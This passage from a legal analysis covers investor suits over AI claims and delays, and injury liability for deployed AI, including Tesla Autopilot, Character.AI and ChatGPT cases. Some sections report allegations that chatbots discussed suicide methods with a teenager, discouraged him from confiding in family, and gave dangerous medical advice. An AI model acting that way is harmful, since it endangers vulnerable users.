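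Kulak also claimed that the Ons had breached their fiduciary duties. He did not win an early ruling on that claim, partly because he became a shareholder only on 30 November 2020, after the presentation had already had its effect, and partly because he had weak evidence that the siblings had diverted company money.

### Regulators and prosecutors

The SEC can act on a false statement before a share price falls, because it need not prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. In March 2024 it brought its first AI-washing cases, against two small investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely saying that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

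In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

The SEC now seems to warn more than it sues. Its staff have told companies not to suggest that their AI is more "autonomous, scalable or mature" than it is, according to *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, a study by the consulting firm Secretariat (Shah, Riper and Nasta). Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that advises companies, noted in July that SEC enforcement had decreased in 2026. In an article the next month, the firm cautioned companies against treating this decrease as a drop in their litigation risk, since investors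 can sue without the SEC's help (Alston & Bird, 2026).

The worst cases can lead to criminal charges. iLearningEngines, an AI company, lost 99% of its peak value of $2.4 billion during the period covered by its investors' suit, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. In April 2026 the Department of Justice indicted its chief executive and chief financial officer for allegedly defrauding investors and banks. Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan have also indicted two executives over AI claims since 2024. Executives convicted in such cases could go to prison, whereas the company and its insurers normally pay to settle a class action.

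### How many suits there are

CRA found 87 AI-related class actions filed from 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. The number rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Its researchers sorted the allegations into eight categories:

| Allegation | Suits |
|---|---|
| Misleading claims about demand for AI products, or about revenue from them | 67 |
| AI-washing, meaning exaggerated capabilities | 37 |
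| Hidden limitations or failures of AI | 25 |
| Inadequate warnings about AI risks | 24 |
| Misleading claims about AI research or investment | 19 |
| False claims that tests had validated the AI | 7 |
| Hidden costs of AI | 6 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 |

The categories add up to far more than 87 because most complaints contain several kinds of allegation. For example, 27 of the 37 AI-washing suits also concerned demand or revenue. Investors have sued most often over how much money AI would make, and less often over whether it worked.

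Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026), which uses data gathered with Stanford Law School, counted 16 suits in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The consulting firm NERA counted 17 and 18 for the same periods, according to Alston & Bird. Shah and colleagues found 51 from 2020 to 2025.

These counts differ because each source used its own test for whether a suit is about AI. Cornerstone includes a suit if its allegations relate to AI and the company makes AI, supplies AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business. CRA searched court dockets for terms such as "machine learning" and read the latest version of each complaint, so it could include allegations that lawyers added after filing. Shah and colleagues began with Stanford's list and removed seven suits that they thought made no specific allegation about AI. CRA included one of those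 seven, a suit against the health testing company Sema4.

Different definitions also explain why Shah and colleagues found AI-washing in 65% of the suits they studied and CRA found it in 43%. Shah and colleagues count false claims that AI increased revenue as AI-washing, while CRA puts them in its category for demand and revenue.

### Why a market loss is not a damages figure

The 15 AI suits in Cornerstone's count made up 13% of core filings (all securities class actions except those about mergers) in the first half of 2026, but 73% of disclosure losses, or $385 billion out of $529 billion. The disclosure loss is the fall in a company's total market value from the trading day before the class period ends to the trading day after it ends. A few very large companies can dominate this figure. On a broader measure, which counts the fall from the company's highest value during the class period,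 two AI suits accounted for $1,235 billion, or 66% of the total for all suits. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), said that "a small number of high-impact matters" could shape the trends.

Cornerstone warns against treating either measure as an estimate of damages. Suppose Larkfield is worth $900 million, and a newspaper reveals that nurses rewrite many of the assistant's answers. On the same day, Larkfield announces the loss of its largest customer for an unrelated reason, and its value falls to $600 million. The disclosure loss is $300 million. If the lost customer explains $100 million of that, the exposure of the falsehood cost $200 million. If half the shares belong to people who bought before the false statement and therefore cannot sue, the others could claim at most $100 million.

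They would probably settle for much less. *Securities Class Action Trends*, by Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, reports that the median settlement in fraud suits in the first half of 2026 was 5.4% of estimated damages. At that rate, Larkfield and its insurers would pay $5.4 million, less than 2% of the headline loss.

### How often investors win

Law360's contributors analyzed nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI suits filed between 2023 and mid-2025. Judges granted every motion at least in part, though the investors suing GigaCloud and General Motors kept some of their claims. Among securities suits of all kinds, judges granted 62% of the motions they decided and denied the rest at least in part, according to The D&O Diary.

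Lawyers disagree about whether courts dismiss AI suits less often than other suits. Investors' lawyers writing about Allbirds say they do. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that this was once true, but that courts dismissed 57% of the AI suits filed in 2023, against 46% of other suits. Cornerstone counted only seven AI suits that year, so the 57% is probably four suits. If courts had dismissed three, the rate would have been 43%, lower than for other suits.

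Few AI suits have settled. Shah and colleagues found eight, with a median settlement of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities suits generally. The amounts ranged from $1.3 million, paid by the e-commerce company Aterian, to $189 million, paid by the self-driving truck company TuSimple. TuSimple's payment was more than 70% of the total, so the eight cases are a poor guide to the size of future settlements. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) reports that 65 securities suits of all kinds were dismissed and 40 settled in the first half of 2026.

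These suits are also slow. The median time from filing to settlement was 3.7 years in the first half of 2026, and most of the AI suits are newer than that. Trials are rare, though juries decided three securities class actions in those six months. One jury found Musk liable for statements about fake accounts on Twitter, and the other two cleared the defendants.

### What the suits make expensive

AI-washing suits penalize companies for exaggerating their use of AI, not for adopting it slowly. If Larkfield postpones its launch and says so, its share price may fall, but investors have no fraud to sue over. They have a case if the chief executive says that 300 clinics already use the assistant when only 12 are trying it. A company can avoid such a suit by improving its AI or by describing it more modestly, and the second usually costs less.

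The suits could still push some companies to hurry their AI deployment. If Larkfield's chief executive has already exaggerated, she may want to make the statement true before anyone checks it. If she succeeds, the share price will not fall on news of the exaggeration, and investors will have no loss to recover. Her lawyers would tell her to correct the statement, but the correction would itself be the corrective disclosure that starts a suit. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies hurry for this reason.

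A few complaints come close to accusing a company of neglecting AI. Investors in LivePerson alleged that the company had diverted resources from its main AI product to buy a medical services business. But they sued over what the company told them about the new business's growth, and they would have had no securities claim if it had described its plan accurately, even if the plan was bad.

The one suit in CRA's category for undisclosed use comes closest to a complaint about unsafe deployment. Investors allege that the health care company CVS secretly used AI to deny elderly people care they needed after leaving hospital, and that it hid how much of its profit depended on this. If the investors win, the money will go to people who overpaid for CVS shares, and the patients would have to bring their own suits.

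## Investor suits over falling behind in AI and over AI accidents

Investors cannot sue a company for fraud merely because its AI is late or weak, but they can sue if the company hid the problem in a way that made its public statements misleading. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 covers deception and manipulation, not mismanagement. The *Macquarie* ruling established that silence alone does not support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b). Investors therefore have little basis for a fraud suit against a company that says little about its AI, even if it is far behind.

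Listed companies find it hard to say little about AI, because analysts ask about it when the companies report their results. Most of the suits below depend on what executives told investors while things were going badly.

### Apple and Microsoft

In June 2024 Apple announced AI upgrades to Siri and said they would arrive with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed them indefinitely. South Korea's National Pension Service now leads a suit on behalf of people who bought Apple shares between May 2024 and May 2025. The fund alleges that Apple barely had a working prototype when it announced the features, and that it demonstrated them with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist, according to *Apple, Inc.*, a case summary by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents the investors.

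The mock-ups are important because a demonstration can imply that the product already works. A launch date alone is a prediction, which the safe harbor protects if the company adds proper warnings.

On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its main argument on Siri is that nothing proves its executives knew at the time that the features would be significantly delayed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). That defense would be irrelevant if lateness were itself unlawful. Kessler Topaz reports that both sides have finished their written arguments but reports no ruling.

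The investors may also have trouble proving that the delay caused their losses. Apple's shares fell almost 5% on 10 March 2025, the first trading day after the announcement, but the Nasdaq index fell 4% that day. The suit also covers Apple's alleged defiance of a court order about its App Store, which accounts for some of the later price falls.

In July 2026 a judge approved a $250 million settlement for iPhone buyers who had accused Apple of false advertising. The settlement pays them up to $95 per device (Miller 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Apple had advertised the delayed Siri features for several months before withdrawing the ads, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2026), *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*. If Apple had not advertised the features until they worked, these customers would have had no such claim, even if the features had arrived just as late.

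The suit against Microsoft, filed on 12 June 2026, comes closer to complaining about weak AI. The D&O Diary (2026) lists what the company allegedly failed to disclose:

- Its Copilot assistants had problems with branding, usability, computing capacity and working with other software.
- Its own flagship AI model ranked well below competitors' models on several benchmark tests.
- To catch up, it needed to spend billions of dollars more and divert computer chips from Azure, its profitable cloud business.
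- As a result, it was failing to turn enough of its business customers into paying Copilot users and was losing market share.

On 28 January 2026 Microsoft reported that Azure's growth had slowed and that it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million commercial users of Microsoft 365. Its shares fell about 10% the next day, a loss of about $357 billion in market value. Labaton Keller Sucharow, the investors' law firm, reports in *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026) that the court appointed it lead counsel on 8 September 2026. The firm represents the same Korean pension fund that is suing Apple. The court does not seem to have ruled on whether the case can proceed.

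Much of the list describes a company that was behind in AI. To show fraud, the investors have to connect each item to something Microsoft said, and they rely on its claims that Copilot had best-in-class capabilities and growing use. The benchmark item looks especially weak because benchmark results are usually public, so Microsoft can argue that its share price already reflected them. The claim about moving chips away from Azure is stronger because outsiders could not have seen that.

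### Losing business to other people's AI

A company can also fall behind because its customers, suppliers or rivals adopt AI. Many visitors reach Reddit, the discussion website, through Google, which in 2024 began showing AI-written answers above its search results, so people who found their answer there no longer needed to click through to Reddit. An investor sued in June 2025, alleging that Reddit knew the AI answers were cutting its traffic in a way that earlier changes to Google's search had not. The D&O Diary (2025) reports that one executive had told analysts "I'm not worried about it" when discussing Google's changes, and had predicted no effect on revenue.

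Reddit's shares fell 4.2% on 2 May 2025, after a third consecutive quarter of slowing user growth, according to Glancy Law's *Reddit, Inc.* They fell more than 4.5% on 19 May and more than 9% on 21 May, after analysts downgraded them, according to BFA Law. Both law firms publicize such cases to investors who might join the suits. In February 2026, Reddit asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had always been open about possible competition from Google, according to Law360's *Tamraz, Jr v. Reddit, Inc. et al*. Kessler Topaz reports no ruling.

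Investors sued ZoomInfo, which sells data and software to sales teams, on 25 June 2026. They accept that its AI products are real, but allege that it promoted them without disclosing that AI was also eroding its older business, because customers were building their own AI sales tools and no longer wanted to pay ZoomInfo per user. The D&O Diary (2026) reports that the shares fell about 33% after the company lowered its forecast on 12 May. There is no known ruling.

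The third case is a derivative suit against the leaders of DoubleVerify, which checks whether real people see online advertisements. The company's shares fell by more than a third on 28 February 2025, after disappointing results. A shareholder sued that December, following a separate class action over much the same facts. According to The D&O Diary, the shareholder alleges the leaders hid that advertisers were moving to closed platforms such as Meta's, where DoubleVerify's tools worked less well, and that competitors were better placed to add AI there. No ruling on the suit is known.

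A DoubleVerify shareholder alleges in a derivative suit, among other things, that the company was behind its rivals in AI. Derivative suits can be about mismanagement, but this shareholder mostly complains about misleading statements. That choice is sensible because exculpation clauses do not cover deliberate deception.

These suits could require companies to be more honest about AI's threat to their business, but would not require them to respond to it. If Reddit had told analysts in 2024 that Google's answers might permanently reduce its visitors by a tenth, and had then done nothing about it, investors would have had no fraud claim, even though their investment would have been worse.

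### The Trade Desk's partly deliberate delay

The investor suit against The Trade Desk comes closest to testing whether investors can sue a company for deploying AI slowly on purpose. The company runs a platform where advertisers buy space on websites and streaming services. In June 2023 it launched Kokai, a platform that uses AI to judge which advertising slots are worth buying, and began moving customers from its older platform, Solimar. It told investors it expected "full adoption" during 2024.

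On 12 February 2025 the company reported quarterly revenue of $741 million, below its forecast of $756 million. Jeff Green, its chief executive, told analysts that running two systems was slowing the company down and that Kokai had reached customers later than expected. He added that "in some cases, the slower Kokai rollout was deliberate". The shares fell by about 33% the next day.

A roofers' union pension fund sued a week after Green's remarks. Its *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) alleged that the company had hidden "self-inflicted execution challenges" that delayed the rollout. The D&O Diary (2025) suggested this might be the start of a new kind of AI suit, in which companies are sued for failing to disclose the risks of introducing AI rather than for exaggerating its benefits.

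Two public pension funds took over the case and changed its emphasis. In their *First Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025), they allege that the company counted customers as having adopted Kokai when they only had access to it. They say that important features were broken or unfinished, that internal dashboards showed executives how few customers were switching, and that Green himself discussed the slow adoption at staff meetings. They also added two later falls in the share price, one of 11% in March 2025 after the trade magazine AdWeek described customers' complaints, and one of about 39% in August after another disappointing report.

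Judge Christina Snyder refused to dismiss any part of the case in March 2026, according to *The Trade Desk, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a summary by Cohen Milstein, one of the investors' law firms. MediaPost's *The Trade Desk Petition To Dismiss Shareholder Suit Is Denied* (2026) reports that she found the allegations, taken together, supported a strong inference of intent. She noted that Green had sold $48 million of shares the day before the February announcement. Kessler Topaz reports that the two sides are now gathering evidence. Snyder assumed for this ruling that the investors' allegations were true, and Trade Desk may still disprove them.

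The company failed to get the suit dismissed even though its rollout was partly deliberate, but this is less alarming for a cautious board than it sounds because the investors allege much more than slowness. They cite the company's specific claims about how many customers had adopted Kokai, internal figures that allegedly contradicted those claims, and executives' sales of more than $465 million of shares in the meantime. Without these allegations, the case would be about a plan that took longer than forecast, and it would probably have failed. Courts do dismiss some suits over companies' statements about their AI products. Seven months earlier, another federal court in California had dismissed one in *Dolly v. GitLab Inc.* (2025), which concerned a maker of software for programmers.

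Green's remark may still have hurt his company. Apple can argue that its executives did not know Siri would be late. Executives who deliberately slow a rollout cannot argue this if they keep telling investors it is on schedule, because they know about the delay from the day they decide on it. The same is true at a company that delays for safety, although nobody has suggested that Trade Desk did.

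Shareholders have since brought a derivative suit as well. Law360's *Trade Desk Brass Face Derivative Suit Over New Ad Platform* reports the allegation that the company's leaders knew customers were slow to adopt Kokai and told investors otherwise. Trade Desk is a Nevada corporation, and Nevada's statute spares directors from damages unless their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A shareholder who complained only that the directors introduced Kokai too slowly or too fast could not win damages from them.

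### Spending too much on AI

Investors also sue companies that hurried into AI. Sprinklr sells software that large companies use to deal with customers online. Its shares fell by about a third in one day in December 2023 after it gave a weak forecast. In 2024, investors accused it of hiding that its expansion into AI-powered call center software was draining money and staff from its core business. LivePerson's investors made the opposite complaint, so managers can't learn from the two suits how much to spend on AI.

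The sums have since grown much larger. Microsoft's capital spending reached $72.4 billion in half a year, and its investors object both that Copilot was weak and that improving it was expensive. The D&O Diary's post on the Microsoft suit also mentions one filed against Oracle in February 2026 over its spending on AI infrastructure, and suggests that many more would follow if companies have invested too much. Such suits would give boards a reason to be cautious about AI spending, but in practice the suits too would depend on what the companies had said.

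### When AI causes an accident

Like a missed launch, an accident lowers a company's share price but does not prove fraud, and at most it shows that an earlier statement was false.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and regulators accused the company of not fully disclosing the dragging. Investors sued General Motors and Cruise, and in 2025 a judge let them proceed over a statement about "the human out of the loop". That statement would have been just as misleading if no one had been hurt.

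By then, Cruise had settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports, but the investors had not yet had a chance to prove their case.

The difference is wider at Tesla, where investors who sued over Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, lost their case, while a Florida jury in August 2025 ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which Autopilot was engaged. The victims had to show that the product was defective and helped cause the crash, but not that anyone at Tesla had meant to deceive them.

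Another group of investors sued Tesla the same month, alleging that it had overstated how well its self-driving technology worked. Passengers had filmed its new robotaxis speeding and braking suddenly during their first days on the road in Austin, Texas, and Tesla's shares had fallen about 6% in two trading days, a loss of about $68 billion in market value. No one had been seriously injured, so few people other than investors had grounds to sue. There is no known ruling on the investors' claims.

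Investors can sometimes recover far more after an AI accident than the people physically at risk. In April 2022 one of TuSimple's self-driving trucks veered across an Arizona highway and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was reported hurt. The company's shares fell when the *Wall Street Journal* described the crash that August, and investors, who already doubted TuSimple's statements about safety, sued. The $189 million settlement was not for the crash alone, because the investors also accused TuSimple of hiding its dealings with a start-up linked to one of its founders.

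These few cases do not establish a typical ratio between what investors and victims recover. An injured person's damages depend on the injury, while investors' damages depend on how much the company was worth and how many people bought shares after a false statement. A large listed company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a failure that injures nobody, while a small private company that makes a fatal error may face no investor suit.

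Larkfield's risk of an investor suit after an accident comes mostly from its earlier assurances. If its chief executive had said "We have tested the assistant on adults' messages and are still testing it on children's", investors would probably have no claim over the baby's injury, though the family could still sue. Careful wording can therefore protect a company from its investors without making its product safer.

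### Announcing a delay for safety

Suppose Larkfield's board votes on Tuesday to wait six months, and the company issues this statement on Wednesday:

> We had planned to launch our assistant this spring. Yesterday our board decided to wait about six months so that we can test it on messages about small children. We expect to lose about 40 clinic contracts as a result.

The share price falls 20%. Investors who buy afterwards know about the delay, so they have not been misled about it. Those who bought earlier must identify a false statement the company made before Wednesday. "We plan to launch in spring" was true until the board voted, and the company had warned that further testing might delay the launch. Investors who argue that the company should have predicted its board's decision still have to prove scienter. They also can't sue under Rule 10b-5 on the ground that the board should have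 launched on time, because that is a complaint about management, which the rule does not cover under *Santa Fe*.

The claim becomes plausible if what executives said didn't match what they knew. If the safety team's memo reached the chief executive in January, and in February she told analysts that testing had gone "perfectly", investors could sue over the February statement and argue that Wednesday's announcement revealed the truth. The reason the company gives for waiting must also be the real one. If Larkfield was waiting mainly because the assistant kept crashing, a statement that mentioned only children's safety might be a misleading half-truth.

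Larkfield can do a good deal to reduce both risks without launching sooner. It can warn early that test results may change the launch date, stop repeating the old date once the board is seriously considering a new one, and announce the decision promptly.

The counter-argument is that lawyers look first for a fall in the share price and only then for a false statement. Trade Desk's first investor suit came seven days after the bad news. Apple's customers sued within two weeks of hearing that Siri's new AI features would be late, and its investors sued in June. A chief executive considering whether to announce a delay may notice how quickly these suits are filed and overlook how many fail. Even a suit that is dismissed can take a year or more and cost a great deal in legal fees, and it will usually name her as a defendant. She may also have made an optimistic statement in the previous year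 that she would rather not defend.

Nobody seems to have measured whether this fear affects decisions about AI, and research on other kinds of bad news is mixed. *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Field, Lowry and Shu, 2005) found no evidence that warning investors early about poor earnings brought on lawsuits, and early warnings seemed to deter some kinds. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies sued over their disclosures generally told investors less afterwards. Early disclosure may therefore be safer, but companies that have been sued do not appear to conclude that.

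A chief executive who fears being sued over a delay could postpone the launch and stay vague about it, which is risky if she has already named a date. Or she could launch on time and have no delay to announce. The share price would almost certainly fall within a day of an announced delay, whereas an accident might never happen, or might happen after she has left. An executive who thinks this way would favor haste even though the law gives investors no claim over an honest delay. Her share options and the threat of an activist campaign would also push her to hurry, so it would be hard to tell how much of her haste came from the fear of being sued.

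## Who pays when a deployed AI system causes harm

People hurt by an AI system can sue the company that made it, the business that used it, or both, and so far they have mostly sued the makers. The largest known award is $243 million, which a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay in August 2025. Tesla is appealing. No suit over a death linked to a chatbot is known to have reached a verdict, so chatbot makers still don't know when they will be liable under American law.

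### Careless makers and careless users

In a negligence claim, the parents of the feverish baby would argue that a reasonably careful company would not have done what Larkfield did. Their best evidence is the safety team's memo, which shows Larkfield knew it had not finished testing the assistant on messages about small children.

Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Juries rarely get exact figures for these, but suppose Larkfield could have made the assistant ask for the patient's age and pass every message about a child under five to a nurse. If this would have cost $100,000, and leaving it out created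 a 2% chance of a $20 million injury, the expected loss was $400,000 and Larkfield was careless.

The clinic can also be careless. The parents would ask whether it found out which patients the tests had covered, whether a nurse checked the assistant's answers, and whether it had ignored earlier mistakes. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the clinic avoid liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

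If a jury blames both companies, it divides the fault between them. In some states each pays only its own share, while in others the family can collect the whole sum from either company, which must then try to recover the other's share. Insurance may not cover the clinic's part, because since January 2026 American insurers have had a standard exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI that they can add to general liability policies.

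Families may sue the maker of an AI system even when an institution provided it to the user. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit against Google by the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina who had confided suicidal thoughts to the company's AI for months. Public schools often have some legal immunity and have far less money than Google.

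### What counts as a defect

In a product liability claim over AI, the dispute is usually about a dangerous design or a missing warning.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The parents could say they expected a medical assistant to treat a baby's fever as urgent. This test works badly for technology that ordinary users don't understand, so many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits instead. They often require the injured person to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as the age question. Larkfield might answer that parents would skip the question, or that sending so many messages to nurses would delay urgent cases. In California, by contrast, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks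 (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978).

A product is also defective if its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A notice saying "not fully tested on children" would have cost Larkfield almost nothing, but the parents would have to show that the notice would have changed what they or the clinic did. A warning does not always excuse a bad design.

These claims seldom reach the clinic, because courts generally treat hospitals and doctors as providing a service rather than selling the devices they use.

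### Whether a chatbot is a product

Makers often reply that their software is not a product. They can point to *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. But it distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. Chatbots are hard to classify under this ruling because they convey ideas, as a book does, but are also software.

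*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to settling the point. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as an alleged component supplier.

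No appeals court reviewed that ruling. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and Conway dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement included Character.AI's founders and that the defendants settled four other cases.

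Google still disputes the point in a suit over another suicide, where it argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No ruling on that motion is known.

If courts accept Google's argument, families can still sue for negligence. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees California's suits over social media, ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but that young users had adequately alleged negligence. That year, a federal judge handling similar suits looked at each feature separately and treated some, such as inadequate parental controls, as possible product defects.

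### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It still protects companies that distribute other people's software. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge used it to dismiss a suit by customers who accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe, though they may refile.

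Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to section 230 protection because their own systems compose the words. The statute does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the content. Makers could argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, but no appeals court is known to have accepted this. Even social media companies, whose users write most of the content, have had trouble using this defense when the complaint is about design. In *Minute Order*, Kuhl (2026) rejected Meta's section 230 argument for a second time in the case of a young user known as K.G.M.

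Character.AI argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, and the case settled before she decided the question. A ruling that chatbot output is fully protected speech would be a serious obstacle to claims about what a chatbot wrote, but less of one to claims about missing age checks.

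### Proving that the AI caused the injury

An injured person must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect or carelessness. Chat transcripts are an unusually good record of what a chatbot wrote. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). But the transcripts can't prove what Mathias would have done if he had never used ChatGPT.

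Population statistics may not help a family prove that a chatbot caused a death. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 vulnerable teenagers would die by suicide in a year without a certain chatbot, and 14 die with it. The chatbot causes 4 of the 14 deaths, or 29%. A family with only these figures could show a 29% chance that the chatbot caused its child's death, which is below the "more likely than not" standard, so the company would pay for none of the four deaths it caused. Transcripts matter because they may let a family show that its own case was one of the four.

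Some older rulings treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it or helped cause it. *Raine v. OpenAI* raises that dispute. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product, had thought about suicide before he used it, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

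Raine is now part of a larger proceeding, in which the court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Many of the users were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local site The San Francisco Focal, counted 33 on 1 December. None is known to have gone to trial.

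Expert testimony may decide these cases. In the social media suits, Kuhl let 10 of the 11 proposed experts testify about harm to young people but barred them all from discussing the companies' intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*.

### The verdict against Tesla

The Tesla jury considered a simpler chain of events. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

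The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for, and that the company had made them overconfident in it. Although McGee was obviously careless, the jury found Tesla 33% at fault for making that carelessness more dangerous. It awarded about $43 million in compensation for Tesla's share and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

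In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set aside the verdict, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to another Chinese site, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and they want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applying that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation would reduce the total to about $172 million.

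Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California with Autopilot engaged, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim based partly on Musk's statements. The terms are secret, so other makers learn little about what such a crash costs.

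### State attorneys general against OpenAI

States can sue without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. Their consumer protection laws usually allow a court to order penalties and changes in conduct if a company misled the public.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, a month before the state sided with Tesla. The complaint also names Sam Altman, alleging that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. Executives can be liable for wrongs in which they personally take part, which is a more direct risk than the oversight claims that directors face.

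On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each state filed its own suit, but the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

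OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The Associated Press notes that the allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

Suits of this kind can lead to very large settlements, such as the $18 billion one Meta agreed to in August 2026 with nearly every state over harm to teenagers. But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the coalition against OpenAI has only eight members, seven of them Republicans, compared with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. No court is known to have ruled on whether these claims can proceed.

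### Harm that lawsuits reach poorly

**Diffuse harm.** If an AI system costs a million people $20 each, none of them is likely to hire a lawyer to recover it. They could join a class action, but only if a court finds their claims similar enough to decide together. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers who said the company had misled them about self-driving. A state can still sue over such losses, but the penalties may not go to the people who lost money.

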